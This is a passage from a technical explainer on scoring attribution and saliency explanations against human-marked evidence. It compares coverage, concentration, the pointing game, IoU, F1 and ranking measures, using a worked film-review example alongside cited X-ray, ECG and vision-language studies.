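Whether 1/4 is unfair depends on what the explanation is for. Someone who only wants to know why the classifier called the review negative doesn't need *flat*, but a film studio collecting every complaint about the acting does. If annotators group interchangeable pieces of evidence, a metric can count a group as covered when the explanation includes at least one of its members. With *dull* and *flat* in one group, an explanation that selects *acting*, *dull* and *throughout* would cover 3/3 groups instead of 3/4 words.

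Redundancy can also lower coverage because of how the attribution method works. Suppose a classifier predicts "negative" if a review contains either *dull* or *flat*. If a review contains both, a method that removes one word at a time would give each a score of zero and select neither. Coverage would then be poor because of the method, since the classifier does respond to both words.

### An explanation that selects everything

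An explanation that selects the whole input has a coverage of 1, because G is always inside S:

|S ∩ G| / |G| = |G| / |G| = 1

Selecting the whole input gets full coverage under every variant that only measures whether the selection includes the evidence, and it requires no information about the model or the input. A saliency map that highlights every pixel includes the second lesion but doesn't help a doctor find it. Ordinary maps can come close to this. Faruqui and Dubey found that diffuse maps from conventionally trained classifiers had relatively high coverage and poor precision.

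Larger selections have higher coverage by chance, even when they leave out part of the input. If an explanation chooses |S| of the N parts of an input at random, its expected coverage is |S|/N. Explanation A selects three of the film review's ten words, so its chance level is 0.3, and its actual coverage is 0.5. Explanation B selects eight, so its chance level is 0.8, and its actual coverage is 1. Both are 0.2 above chance. Three random words would include at least two of the four marked words one time in three, and eight random words would include all four equally often, so B's perfect coverage is no more impressive than A's 0.5.

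LEMON's median coverage of 97.2% also needs to be compared with the coverage expected by chance. Qin and colleagues compare the real ellipses with randomly shifted copies for another of their scores, but they give no such baseline for GT-Cov@K. If the eight patches took up 60% of an X-ray, an ellipse in a random position would have an expected coverage of about 60%, so a median of 97.2% would be far more informative if the patches took up only 10%. The patches' median precision, weighted by attribution, was 41.2%. If precision by area was similar, the patches took up roughly 2.4 times the area of the ellipses (0.972/0.412), which could be a large part of the image when the ellipse surrounds an enlarged heart.

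AC seems to offer better but incomplete protection. Attribution to distractors reduces the share left for relevant sentences, and a perfect score requires at least half of the total attribution to be on relevant text. But an attribution that treats every sentence equally still gets a perfect score whenever there are no more distractors than relevant sentences. With four relevant sentences and three distractors, for example, each sentence receives 1/7, or about 0.143, which is above the minimum of 0.125. AC is therefore 1, even though the explanation doesn't distinguish the question from the filler.

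In the mathematics example that Walker and Ewetz show, the relevant sentences are the odd-numbered ones, so the distractors can't outnumber them. If the other questions have the same layout, a uniform attribution would score 1 on all of them, well above the best result for any real method. CAGE may then score higher only because it spreads attribution more evenly over the prompt, and AC alone can't show that it is better at separating relevant sentences from distractors.

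## Concentration, or how much of the explanation falls on the human evidence

An explanation that selects every word of the film review has full coverage, but six of its ten words are ones that nobody marked. Concentration measures that fault. If S is the selected set and G is the human evidence, then

concentration = |S ∩ G| / |S|

This is precision. It has the same numerator as coverage, but the denominator is the number of parts the explanation selected instead of the number people marked. With a cut-off of 0.10, "The acting was dull and flat throughout but nicely lit" gives these results:

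| | Words selected | Marked words among them | Concentration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation A | 3 | dull, flat | 2/3 |
| Explanation B | 8 | acting, dull, flat, throughout | 4/8 |
| Whole review | 10 | acting, dull, flat, throughout | 4/10 |

Coverage can't fall as a selection grows, but concentration can rise or fall. If explanation A also selected *acting*, its concentration would rise to 3/4, while adding *but* instead would lower it to 2/4.

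Low concentration can be a sign that the model relied on the background, as with the streetcar and its tracks. In another of Boggust and colleagues' photographs, the model wrongly answered "arctic fox", apparently because of the snow.

### Concentration without a cut-off

The soft version of concentration uses the scores themselves. If aᵢ is the score of part i, and no score is negative,

concentration = (sum of aᵢ over the marked parts) / (sum of aᵢ over all parts)

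*Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (Arras, Osman and Samek, 2020) calls this relevance mass accuracy, also known as the energy-based pointing game. Explanation A scores 0.70 + 0.15 = 0.85, and explanation B scores 4 × 0.15 = 0.60.

A beats B on both versions, but by more on the soft one. *Nicely* makes up a third of A's selected set but only a tenth of A's total score.

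The soft version can also be much lower than the hard one. Suppose an image has 10,000 pixels and people marked 500 of them. A saliency map gives each marked pixel a score of 1 and every other pixel 0.05. With a cut-off of 0.5, the hard score is perfect. The soft score is only 500 / (500 + 475), or about 0.51, because the faint scores on the 9,500 background pixels, which a viewer might not notice, add up to almost as much as the strong ones on the object.

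A few extreme scores can have the same effect. Arras and colleagues found that relevance mass accuracy varied more from image to image than a score based only on pixel rankings, and they attribute this to the mass score's sensitivity to isolated pixels with very high values.

They preferred relevance mass accuracy to measures of overlap such as IoU because a model may recognise an object from one part of it. An attribution confined to that part would have a low IoU with the whole object but a relevance mass accuracy of 1.

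Both versions of concentration are 0/0 when the explanation is empty, as explanation A is at a cut-off of 0.80. Arras and colleagues found that Grad-CAM sometimes produced a map of zeros, and they left those cases out of their analysis. That is a reasonable way to avoid an undefined score, but it also removes cases where the method failed to explain anything, so a paper should report how many it left out.

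### The pointing game

The pointing game checks only whether the highest-scoring part of the input is inside the human evidence. Each input counts as a hit or a miss, and the score for a dataset is the share of hits. In *xaitimesynth*, a software package for testing attributions on time series, Baer (2026) credits the test to a 2018 paper on Excitation Backprop, an attribution method for image networks.

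Explanations A and B both pass the pointing game, so it can't distinguish between them. A's highest-scoring word is *dull*, which people marked. B has four words tied for the highest score at 0.15, and people marked all four, so B passes however the tie is broken.

It can also disagree with relevance mass accuracy:

- If *dull* has 0.15 and the six unmarked words share the other 0.85 equally, each unmarked word has about 0.14. The explanation passes the pointing game with a concentration of only 0.15.
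- If the four marked words have 0.19 each and *but* has 0.24, the explanation fails with a concentration of 0.76.

With images, researchers often count a near miss as a hit, because the exact position of the highest-scoring pixel is noisy and annotators draw imprecise edges. A common tolerance is 15 pixels, which affects small objects much more than large ones. Adding a 15-pixel margin increases the area of a 100 × 100 pixel square to about 1.7 times its original size, but that of a 10 × 10 pixel square to about 14 times. Results with different tolerances are therefore hard to compare, especially for small lesions.

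The problem is even clearer in text. With a tolerance of one word, an explanation of the film review would pass if it pointed at any of the first eight words, including *was* and *but*, and would fail only if it pointed at *nicely* or *lit*.

### How high a score chance would give

A uniform attribution gives every part the same score and contains no information about the model. If an input has n parts, its relevance mass accuracy is

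|G| × (1/n) = |G| / n

For the film review, this is 4/10, or 0.40. It is also the expected precision of a random selection and the chance that a random word passes the pointing game. Unlike chance coverage, it doesn't depend on how many words the explanation selects.

A large marked region raises the score of any explanation. If an object fills 80% of a photograph, an attribution with a concentration of 0.82 is barely better than a uniform one, which would score 0.80. A concentration of 0.30 on a lesion that fills 5% of an X-ray is six times the uniform score of 0.05.

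The chance level also helps to interpret low scores. Bin Zaqy and Bent (2026), in *Attribution Through the Decoder*, studied networks that predict a direction, such as where someone is looking. These networks output a vector, and a fixed final step keeps its direction and discards its length. The researchers made images in which one half determined the direction and the other half determined only the length, so the second half could not affect the prediction. Chance was 0.5 because the relevant region was half of each image. Standard attributions, calculated before the final step, put up to 72% of their mass on the irrelevant half, which gives a concentration as low as 0.28, well below chance. The relevant half was known from the design and not from human marks, so annotation errors cannot explain the low score.

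Arras and colleagues' results show how much the choice of region can matter. They tested attributions on computer-generated pictures of coloured shapes, with questions about a single object, such as the material of a small cyan sphere. Integrated Gradients had a mean relevance mass accuracy of 0.71 when only that object counted as evidence, and above 0.90 when every object in the picture counted. Some of this increase is informative, because it shows that most of the misplaced attribution fell on other objects rather than the background. But a larger region would raise any attribution's score somewhat.

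Scores also rose when they kept only questions about objects of at least 1,000 pixels. The mean rose from 0.49 to 0.82 for Gradient, which scores a pixel by how much a small change in it would affect the output, and from 0.85 to 0.91 for layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the prediction score backwards through the network. Chance probably accounts for little of Gradient's improvement, since one object is unlikely to fill a tenth of a picture that contains three to ten objects and a lot of empty floor. Arras and colleagues suggest that questions about small or partly hidden objects are harder for the model. Attributions that blur past an object's edges may also lower the scores for small objects. If an even attribution spills over the edge by one pixel on every side, its concentration is 0.69 for a 10 × 10 object and 0.91 for a 40 × 40 object.

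To compare inputs with different amounts of marked evidence, we can rescale the score so that chance is 0 and perfect concentration is 1:

(concentration − |G|/n) / (1 − |G|/n)

Explanation A then scores 0.75 and explanation B scores 0.33.

Baer's package includes a different correction from eye-tracking research, called normalized attribution correspondence. It subtracts the mean score from each part's score, divides by the standard deviation, and averages the results over the marked parts. A random attribution averages 0 however much of the input people marked. But the ranking reverses, with explanation A scoring about 0.55 and explanation B about 0.91. A's score of 0.70 for *dull* makes its standard deviation large, and the zeros for *acting* and *throughout* lower its average. The correction removes the advantage of a large marked region, but the resulting score doesn't measure concentration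 alone.

A uniform attribution can also be too easy a baseline to beat. Photographers tend to put their subject in the middle, and Arras and colleagues note that pointing at the centre of the image does well in the pointing game. An explanation method that favours the centre would beat the uniform baseline without reflecting anything about the model. For ordinary photographs, a fixed blob in the centre is a more demanding baseline.

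### Negative scores

Many attribution methods produce negative scores for parts that count against an answer. The soft formula doesn't work with these directly. Suppose explanation A had signs, with positive scores for words that pushed the classifier towards "negative review" and negative scores for words that pushed it away:

| Word | Signed score | Absolute value | Positive only |
|---|---|---|---|
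| dull (marked) | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| flat (marked) | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| nicely | −0.10 | 0.10 | 0 |
| lit | −0.05 | 0.05 | 0 |
| **Concentration** | 0.85/0.70 = 1.21 | 0.85/1.00 = 0.85 | 0.85/0.85 = 1.00 |

The signed scores give a concentration above 1, which is impossible for a share. If the positive and negative scores had summed to zero, the formula would have divided by zero. Researchers have to take absolute values or drop the negative scores before computing concentration.

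I think positive-only scores are better when people marked evidence for the right answer and a score's sign shows whether that part supported the answer. *Nicely* and *lit* are reasons to call the review positive, so annotators were right not to mark them as evidence for "negative", and their negative scores in the explanation are correct. Taking absolute values lowers A's concentration even though its scores for these words are consistent with the annotations.

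Absolute values can also produce a high concentration when the model has made a serious error. Suppose the classifier had learned that *dull* is a sign of a positive review, and an accurate explanation gave it −0.70, with 0.15 for *flat*, 0.10 for *nicely*, and 0.05 for *lit*. Concentration would be 0.85 with absolute values and 0.15/0.30, or 0.50, with positive scores alone. But using only positive scores leaves out *dull*, the word that affected the model most. Absolute values are better for finding which words mattered, whatever their direction.

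Sometimes the sign of a score doesn't show whether an input supports or opposes the prediction. A pixel's gradient is positive if making the pixel brighter would raise the score for "dog", and negative if making it darker would, so a black nose can be good evidence for a dog and still have a negative gradient. Boggust and colleagues use absolute values for gradients but keep only positive contributions for LIME, whose scores do show whether a region supports the prediction. In the networks that Bin Zaqy and Bent studied, the sign can show whether an input turns the predicted direction clockwise or anticlockwise. Bin Zaqy and Bent use absolute values because both turns change the answer.

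Colour images also require a choice about how to combine the separate scores each pixel can have for red, green and blue. If these are 0.3, −0.2 and 0, adding them gives the pixel 0.1, while dropping the negative score first gives it 0.3. Arras and colleagues found no agreed way to combine the scores, so they tried ten ways and reported the one that gave each explanation method its best result. For relevance mass accuracy, the best options generally squared the scores before adding them, sometimes after dropping the negative ones.

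Squaring removes the signs, but it also increases the influence of the highest scores. It would raise explanation A's concentration from 0.85 to 0.98 and explanation B's from 0.60 to 0.69, without changing how the method ranked the words. Relevance mass accuracy computed from squared scores is therefore not comparable with relevance mass accuracy computed from unsquared scores.

### Concentrated on the evidence, or just sparse

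Concentration is easy to confuse with sparsity, which doesn't depend on human evidence. Two common measures of sparsity are the Gini index and entropy.

The Gini index, which economists use for income inequality, is 0 when every part has the same score and approaches 1 when a single part has the whole score. With the scores sorted from lowest to highest,

Gini = Σᵢ (2i − n − 1) aᵢ / (n Σᵢ aᵢ)

Entropy goes in the other direction. If pᵢ is part i's share of the total score,

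entropy = −Σᵢ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

It is 0 when one part has everything and highest when the score is spread evenly. Two explanations that each choose a single word show why neither measure can replace concentration:

| Explanation | Gini index | Entropy (bits) | Concentration by mass | Coverage (cut-off 0.10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation A | 0.80 | 1.32 | 0.85 | 2/4 |
| Explanation B | 0.28 | 2.97 | 0.60 | 4/4 |
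| Everything on *lit* | 0.90 | 0 | 0 | 0/4 |
| Everything on *dull* | 0.90 | 0 | 1 | 1/4 |
| Spread evenly over the marked words | 0.60 | 2.00 | 1 | 4/4 |

The explanations that select only *lit* and only *dull* are both as sparse as possible, but the first has no concentration and the second has perfect concentration. The last explanation matches the human evidence exactly but is less sparse than either, because it selects all four words that people marked.

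*Dull* also shows the main weakness of concentration, which is that a single marked word is enough for a perfect score even if the explanation leaves out three quarters of the evidence. The tractor whose attribution fell mainly on a tyre was a similar case, and the model classified it correctly. In another of Boggust and colleagues' photographs, the attribution was almost entirely on the marked object, but the model used too little of it, only a small area of black and white spots, and wrongly predicted "dalmatian".

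On real text, too, sparser explanations do not necessarily agree better with human evidence. *EvalxNLP* (Dhaini, Hussain and colleagues, 2025) compared eight attribution methods on film reviews in which people had marked the evidence. Integrated Gradients was the sparsest, with a Gini index of 0.51, but had the lowest score for ranking marked words above unmarked ones, at 0.245. SHAP, which scores a word by its average contribution across different combinations of words, had the highest ranking score, 0.290, with a Gini index of 0.43. The other seven methods' ranking scores were all between 0.245 and 0.256, so their order means little. Although their Gini indices ranged from 0.29 to 0.51, the sparser methods showed no clear advantage.

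Dhaini and colleagues interpret the sparsity result as a sign that Integrated Gradients' explanations are simpler and easier to understand. The explanations may well be simpler, but a short list of words won't necessarily help a reader understand a decision better if the words seem irrelevant.

Neither sparsity nor concentration measures whether the important parts of an image are close together. Twenty bright pixels have the same Gini index whether they form one patch or are scattered across the image. Mesgari, Ma and colleagues (2026) propose a measure for this in *Structural Compactness as a Complementary Criterion for Explanation Quality*. They take the top 20% of pixels by absolute score, then calculate the area of the smallest convex shape around them and the length of the shortest network of lines that connects them. The compactness score is high when both are small.

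On 250 photographs, compactness generally rose with sparsity. But it had no consistent correlation with relevance rank accuracy, which measures how many of the top-ranked pixels are inside the marked region, so a compact map can still highlight the wrong place.

Grad-CAM may produce compact explanations that fall in the wrong place. It had by far the highest compactness in the main comparison, at 265 on one network, compared with 116 for Integrated Gradients. In Arras and colleagues' tests, it was one of the two worst methods at putting attribution on the right object. The two studies used different networks and images, so the comparison is only suggestive, but the way Grad-CAM works could explain both results. It calculates its scores on a coarse grid, often 7 × 7, and enlarges the grid to fit the image, which produces smooth blobs that may not line up with the object.

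### Names that suggest the wrong measure

Some measures of concentration have "coverage" in their names. Boggust and colleagues' "Saliency Coverage" is one, and another is the "Relative-Attention Coverage Ratio" in *Zooming without Zooming* (Wei, He and colleagues, 2026), which is the soft version of concentration calculated from a model's attention. The word "concentration" can also mislead. Mesgari and colleagues use "relevance concentration" to describe Grad-CAM's high compactness, which doesn't measure whether the map falls on human evidence.

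The denominator is a more reliable guide than the name:

| Name | Numerator | Denominator | Measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ground Truth Coverage | marked parts selected | all marked parts | coverage |
| GT-Cov@K | marked area selected | all marked area | coverage |
| Saliency Coverage | marked parts selected | all selected parts | concentration |
| Relative-Attention Coverage Ratio | attention inside the box | all attention | concentration |
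| Attribution mass ratio | absolute attribution inside the relevant region | all absolute attribution | concentration |

The difference changes how we should interpret Wei and colleagues' results. Their benchmark, ZoomBench, has 845 questions about small details in images, each with a box around the region needed to answer it. They trained three vision-language models to find such details and compared each with its original version:

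| Model | Attention inside the box, before and after | Accuracy on ZoomBench, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| 4B | 17.34% → 21.45% | 40.24% → 55.74% |
| 7B | 12.44% → 13.39% | 42.49% → 55.62% |
| 8B | 17.39% → 21.64% | 37.87% → 58.11% |

The best model's score of 21.64% means that about a fifth of its attention was inside the box. The model may still have attended to every part of the box, whereas a coverage score of 21.64% would mean that it overlooked most of the relevant region. The boxes are also small. Wei and colleagues give a tenth of the image as an example of a maximum size for the regions in their training questions, and they built the benchmark in a similar way. If its boxes have the same limit, evenly spread attention would score below 10%, and 21.64% is more than twice the chance level.

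Wei and colleagues take the higher scores as a sign that training taught the models to find and use small details. The 7B model fits this explanation less well, since its accuracy rose by 13 percentage points while its concentration rose by less than one.

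## The trade-off between coverage and concentration, and scores that combine them

Coverage and concentration have the same numerator, the number of marked parts that an explanation selects. If R is coverage (recall) and P is concentration (precision), we can rearrange both definitions to give that number:

P × |S| = |S ∩ G| = R × |G|

It follows that P / R = |G| / |S|, so the ratio of the two scores depends only on the number of parts the explanation selects and the number of parts people marked.

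With a cut-off of 0.10, explanation A of "The acting was dull and flat throughout but nicely lit" selects three words, and people marked four. Its concentration (2/3) is therefore 4/3 of its coverage (1/2), as it would be for any three words that included a marked one. Replacing *nicely* with *acting* would raise both scores, to 3/3 and 3/4. As long as the explanation selects three words, any change that raises one score also raises the other.

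The trade-off comes from changing the size. If we add words to explanation A in order of their scores, we get:

| Words selected | Coverage | Concentration |
|---|---|---|
| dull | 1/4 | 1/1 |
| dull, flat | 2/4 | 2/2 |
| dull, flat, nicely | 2/4 | 2/3 |
| dull, flat, nicely, lit | 2/4 | 2/4 |
| all ten | 4/4 | 4/10 |

The last row jumps to ten words because A scores the other six at 0, so no cut-off can separate them.

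Size also limits each score. An explanation that selects more parts than people marked can't have a concentration above |G| / |S|, and one that selects fewer can't have a coverage above |S| / |G|. Explanation B selects eight words and has a concentration of 4/8, the most that eight words allow, so its concentration is low only because of its size. Explanation A selects three words, so it could have had a concentration of 3/3 and a coverage of 3/4, but it reached two thirds of each.

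All of this assumes that both scores use the same selected set. The soft version of concentration uses the whole attribution instead, so it can rise while coverage and hard concentration both fall.

### F1 and IoU

F1 is the harmonic mean of the two scores, which is closer to the lower score than the ordinary average is. Medical imaging papers usually call it the Dice coefficient.

F1 = 2PR / (P + R) = 2|S ∩ G| / (|S| + |G|)

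IoU divides the same overlap by the number of parts in either set:

IoU = |S ∩ G| / |S ∪ G|

The union contains |S| + |G| − |S ∩ G| parts. Dividing that by |S ∩ G| gives 1/IoU = 1/P + 1/R − 1, and therefore

IoU = PR / (P + R − PR)

Since 2/F1 = 1/P + 1/R, we can also calculate F1 directly from IoU:

F1 = 2·IoU / (1 + IoU)

| Selection | Coverage | Concentration | IoU | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
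| Explanation A, cut-off 0.10 | 2/4 | 2/3 | 0.40 | 0.57 |
| Explanation B, cut-off 0.10 | 4/4 | 4/8 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| *dull* and *flat* only | 2/4 | 2/2 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| Whole review | 4/4 | 4/10 | 0.40 | 0.57 |

F1 always rises when IoU rises, so the two rank explanations of a single input the same way, but their averages over several inputs can rank methods differently. Suppose one method has IoUs of 0 and 1 on two reviews, and another has 0.45 on both. The first has the higher mean IoU, 0.50 against 0.45. But an IoU of 0.45 corresponds to an F1 of 0.62, so the second has the higher mean F1, 0.62 against 0.50. F1 scores partial overlaps higher than IoU does but equals it at 0 and 1, so a method that is perfect on some inputs and useless on others compares better on mean IoU than on mean F1.

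Explanation B has the same F1 score as the selection of *dull* and *flat*, although B selects four unmarked words and the other selection omits two marked ones. In real data, too, equal F1 scores can result from different kinds of disagreement. When DeYoung and colleagues compared individual annotators with a majority vote, the mean F1 was 0.799 for both film reviews and e-SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs. For e-SNLI, precision and recall were similar, at 0.812 and 0.853. For film reviews they were 0.693 and 0.989, so each annotator marked almost everything in the majority set and a good deal outside it.

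The table also shows a tie between explanation A and the whole review. Selecting everything gives an IoU of |G| / N, where N is the number of parts in the input. This is 0.40 here because people marked 40% of the words. For a lesion that fills 5% of an X-ray, it would be 0.05. F1 and IoU therefore penalise an explanation that selects everything, but the penalty is small when people marked a lot of the input.

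### Scoring the ranking instead of one selection

Relevance rank accuracy, from Arras and colleagues, sets the cut-off k to the number of parts people marked, |G|, so users don't have to choose one. The score is recall@k, the share of the marked parts that rank among the top k. Because |S| = |G|, precision, recall and F1 are equal. For the film review, k is 4. Explanation A scores 0.50 and explanation B scores 1.00, while a random ranking would average 0.40.

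Arras and colleagues say that relevance rank accuracy, like relevance mass accuracy, doesn't require an attribution to match the object's outline. But a perfect score requires every marked part to rank above every unmarked one. The explanation that puts all its relevance on *dull* leaves the other nine words tied at zero. If three of them are chosen at random to fill the rest of the top four, the expected score is 0.50.

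Average precision considers every possible cut-off. As the cut-off falls, coverage rises in steps, and each step contributes its increase in coverage multiplied by the concentration at that point:

average precision = Σₙ (Rₙ − Rₙ₋₁) × Pₙ

For explanation A, *dull* and *flat* each add 0.25 × 1. *Nicely* and *lit* add nothing because they don't increase coverage. The remaining six words have the same score, so they enter together and add 0.50 × 0.40. The total is 0.70. Explanation B ranks all four marked words first and scores 1.00.

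B scores much higher than A on both ranking measures, even though A puts more of its attribution on marked words (0.85 against 0.60). A ranking ignores how far apart the scores are, so B can rank the marked words above the others with scores of only 0.15 against 0.10. Average precision also gives some credit to an explanation that is completely wrong. If all the attribution is on *lit*, the marked words tie for last with the rest of the review, and average precision is still 0.40.

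That minimum varies a lot between datasets. For attributions with graded scores, DeYoung and colleagues report the area under the precision–recall curve (AUPRC), which average precision approximates, and include random scores as a baseline:

| Dataset | Random | Attention | Gradient | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reports of medical trials | 0.014 | 0.506 | 0.016 | 0.014 |
| Film reviews | 0.259 | 0.417 | 0.385 | 0.280 |
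| Commonsense questions | 0.594 | 0.606 | 0.585 | 0.544 |

LIME's highest score in the table is 0.544, on the commonsense questions, where it does worse than random. These questions average 28 words and people marked much of the text, whereas a trial report runs to thousands of words with very few marked. An AUPRC of 0.5 would therefore be excellent for the trial reports but poor for the questions.

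### Matching words or matching passages

For models that select words outright instead of scoring them, DeYoung and colleagues use two versions of F1. Token F1 compares individual words, as in the film review calculations above. IOU F1 compares passages. It counts a selected passage as a match if its IoU with some marked passage is above 0.5, and calculates F1 from the matches. They chose partial matching because one extra word would prevent an exact match but usually wouldn't change the meaning.

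In the film review, people marked three passages: *acting*, *dull* and *flat throughout*. With a cut-off of 0.10, explanation A also selects three: *dull*, *flat* and *nicely*. Only *dull* matches, because *flat* has an IoU of exactly 0.5 with *flat throughout*, which is too low to count as a match. A's IoU F1 is therefore 1/3. Explanation B selects the first eight words, which form a single passage. Its IoU with each marked passage is at most 2/8, so B has no matches and scores 0, although its token F1 is higher than A's.

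The two measures also disagree on real film reviews. DeYoung and colleagues tested a model in which one part selects words and another predicts the label from those words alone. They trained one version with human marks and another with only the labels:

| Training | IOU F1 | Token F1 |
|---|---|---|
| With human marks | 0.124 | 0.285 |
| Labels only | 0.012 | 0.322 |

The version trained on labels alone selected more of the right words, relative to its errors, but almost none of the right passages. This could happen if it selected scattered words or very long stretches of text.

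This version's token F1 of about 0.32 isn't impressive either. In the film reviews with exhaustive marks, people marked 19.10% of the text. If the test reviews are similar, selecting every word would give about the same score (2 × 0.191 / 1.191 ≈ 0.32).

IOU F1 suits readers who want an explanation to pick out whole phrases or sentences, and token F1 those who want it to pick out the right words. IOU F1 is also only as reliable as annotators' choices about where a passage starts and ends.

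### Eight patterns instead of one score

Boggust and colleagues keep coverage and concentration apart. Their method, Shared Interest, combines the two scores and IoU with whether the model's answer was right, and sorts inputs into eight patterns:

| Rule | Model is right | Model is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| High IoU | Human aligned | Confuser |
| High concentration, low coverage | Sufficient subset | Insufficient subset |
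| High coverage, low concentration | Context dependent | Context confusion |
| Low IoU | Sufficient context | Distractor |

Adding correctness helps because the same scores suggest different problems depending on whether the model is right. In one photograph, the model correctly identified a snowmobile from the rider's helmet. Its attribution had a low IoU with the snowmobile, which makes it a case of sufficient context, and the model might fail on a snowmobile with no helmet nearby. Another photograph showed a moped in front of a church, and the model answered "church". IoU was low again, but the model had responded to a different object, and its answer counted as wrong partly because the photograph's only label was "moped".

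The confuser pattern can also expose problems with labels. In one case, the attribution was on the labelled vehicle, but the label was "moped" and the model answered "motor scooter". An example of an insufficient subset is a photograph of two whippets in a shopping cart, labelled "shopping cart". The model relied on the dogs' faces, which were inside the marked box, and answered "whippet". An example of context confusion is a trailer truck that the model called a harvester, apparently because of the field beside it.

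The rules overlap as written. IoU cannot exceed coverage or concentration, since the union is at least as large as either set. If an attribution is entirely inside a tractor's box and covers a tenth of it, its IoU is 0.10, so it satisfies both the rule for a sufficient subset and the low-IoU rule for sufficient context. Requiring both coverage and concentration to be low in the last row would fix this. That fits how Boggust and colleagues use the pattern for beer reviews, where they describe the selected words and the marks as disjoint.

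The paper's main text gives no numbers for "high" and "low". If "high" means at least 0.7 for every score, an explanation with coverage and concentration of 0.8 fits no pattern, because its IoU is only 0.67. The team developed the eight patterns by repeatedly sorting and examining examples. The patterns are more useful for finding inputs to inspect than for reporting exact percentages.

### Training classifiers towards radiologists' boxes

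Developers can also shift these scores by changing the model. Faruqui and Dubey trained 224 chest X-ray classifiers, covering every combination of seven conditions, eight loss functions and four strengths of supervision. A loss function is the quantity that training tries to minimise. Theirs adds a penalty for explanations that fall outside the radiologists' boxes:

total loss = classification loss + α × (1 − top-half precision)

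Top-half precision is the share of the highest-scoring half of a Grad-CAM map that is inside the boxes. Seven of the eight loss functions used this penalty and differed in which model output Grad-CAM explained, while the eighth was the classification loss alone. The penalty's strength, α, was 0.25, 0.50, 0.75 or 1.00. The penalty doesn't reward filling a box, because the boxes contain a lot of normal tissue and Faruqui and Dubey expected that requiring full overlap would produce diffuse maps.

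They then compared averages over the 49 penalised models at each strength. As α increased, the share of boxes covered and top-half precision both fell, while the share of total saliency inside the boxes rose. Median accuracy stayed about the same, but the mean fell slightly and accuracy varied more, so stronger supervision seems to have hurt some models.

Faruqui and Dubey describe this as a trade-off between coverage and precision, but only one of the two precision scores moved against coverage. Top-half precision always uses half of the map, and at a fixed size we would expect it to fall along with coverage. The score that rose was the soft one. An invented map of 100 squares, with two boxes of 20 squares each, shows how this can happen:

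| | Diffuse map | Focused map |
|---|---|---|
| Scores in first box | 1 | 1 |
| Scores in second box | 1 | 0 |
| Scores outside the boxes | 0.8 on 10 squares, 0.6 on 40, 0 on 10 | 0.02 on 30 squares, 0 on 30 |
| Boxes covered | 2/2 | 1/2 |
| Top-half precision | 40/50 = 0.80 | 20/50 = 0.40 |
| Share of total saliency in boxes | 40/72 = 0.56 | 20/20.6 = 0.97 |

The focused map has only 20 strong squares, so the other 30 squares in its top half are almost blank. They lower top-half precision but hardly affect the share of total saliency. A doctor would see one clear spot on this map, in the right place, and nothing on the second box. A real Grad-CAM map may have zeros over more than half its area, in which case the "top half" isn't well defined and the argument is only approximate.

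The drop in top-half precision is still odd, since the penalty was supposed to raise it. The printed formula turns the top half into zeros and ones, which don't change when the scores change slightly, so they would give no training signal. The code may instead have kept the actual scores in the top half. The penalty would then have rewarded putting more saliency inside the boxes rather than more of the top-ranked pixels, which would fit the results.

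Not every difference between the models was a trade-off. When Grad-CAM explained only the output for the disease, without comparing it with the output for "no disease", the maps did poorly on all three scores. Using the squared difference between the two outputs gave the most consistent results. In an example for fluid around the lung, peak validation accuracy was about one percentage point lower with this version at α = 0.25 than with ordinary training.

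### Spreading credit over a heartbeat

The same trade-off can appear without any change to the model. *GRAIL* (Menadjiev, Shen and colleagues, 2026) explains classifiers of time series such as electrocardiograms (ECGs), which record the heart's electrical activity. The method divides each heartbeat into regions that cardiologists recognise, such as the QRS complex, the sharp spike when the main chambers contract. It then gives each region credit for its effect on the prediction. To compare the result with human evidence, it must divide each region's credit among its time steps.

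One option is to give every time step in a region an equal share. Another is to give larger shares to the steps that change the prediction most when hidden. Menadjiev and colleagues use a softened version of the second option by default, which hides six steps at a time and spreads part of the credit evenly. They tested both on two sets of ECGs, once with the cardiologists' region boundaries and once with boundaries found automatically:

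| ECG data | Region boundaries | AUPRC, even / sharpened | Pointing game, even / sharpened |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIT-BIH and QT | given | 0.688 / 0.594 | 0.637 / 0.637 |
| MIT-BIH and QT | found automatically | 0.379 / 0.375 | 0.588 / 0.700 |
| LUDB | given | 0.630 / 0.499 | 0.500 / 0.625 |
| LUDB | found automatically | 0.193 / 0.249 | 0.625 / 0.750 |

When the boundaries were given, even spreading had the higher AUPRC on both datasets, and more sharpening widened the gap. Hiding one step at a time, with no even share, reduced AUPRC to 0.406 on the first dataset. Menadjiev and colleagues also measured precision and recall separately across cut-offs. In all four settings, even spreading gave better recall, and some form of sharpening gave better precision. The LUDB results rest on only 16 evaluations per setting, and Menadjiev and colleagues treat them as indicating a direction at most.

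The film review shows why spreading attribution helps recall. Explanation A gives the marked words 0.85 in total, almost all of it to *dull*. If we divide the 0.85 equally, each marked word gets about 0.21, more than *nicely* or *lit* gets. Coverage at a cut-off of 0.10 then rises from 2/4 to 4/4 and average precision from 0.70 to 1.00, while the share of attribution on marked words stays at 0.85.

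This only works if we already know which words belong together. In the ECG test with given boundaries, the regions came from the same annotations as the human evidence, so spreading credit evenly filled the marked region exactly. When the boundaries were found automatically, some credit went to time steps outside the marked region, and the AUPRC advantage disappeared on the first dataset and reversed on LUDB.

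Neither option changes how much credit a region gets. On synthetic data with given regions, both scored 0.620 on a test of whether the credits predict how the model responds when each region is replaced. A researcher can therefore improve recall or precision by redrawing the same explanation, without learning anything more about the model.

### Which error costs more

In two case studies by Boggust and colleagues, people judged low coverage differently. A dermatologist agreed with a skin-lesion classifier's correct diagnoses but was concerned when the attribution covered only part of the lesion, because the unused parts sometimes contained signs of cancer. The researcher who had helped develop Sufficient Input Subsets wanted small selections, since finding them is the method's purpose. Low coverage with high concentration was a good result there, especially when the omitted words were uninformative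 ones that annotators had marked along with the rest of a sentence. Each judgement came from one person, but together they show that low coverage isn't always a fault.

Omissions usually matter more than false highlights when someone will act only on what is highlighted, as a reviser correcting a translation might. False highlights matter more when each one takes time or money to follow up. To find out whether a classifier relies on the background, it makes sense to start with the inputs that have low concentration, since coverage can be low even for a sound classifier if it needs only part of an object.

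How completely annotators marked the evidence also affects which score deserves more weight. DeYoung and colleagues note that recall directly measures completeness only if annotators marked all the evidence, and is a noisy measure otherwise.

If one error is clearly worse, a weighted version of F1 can take this into account:

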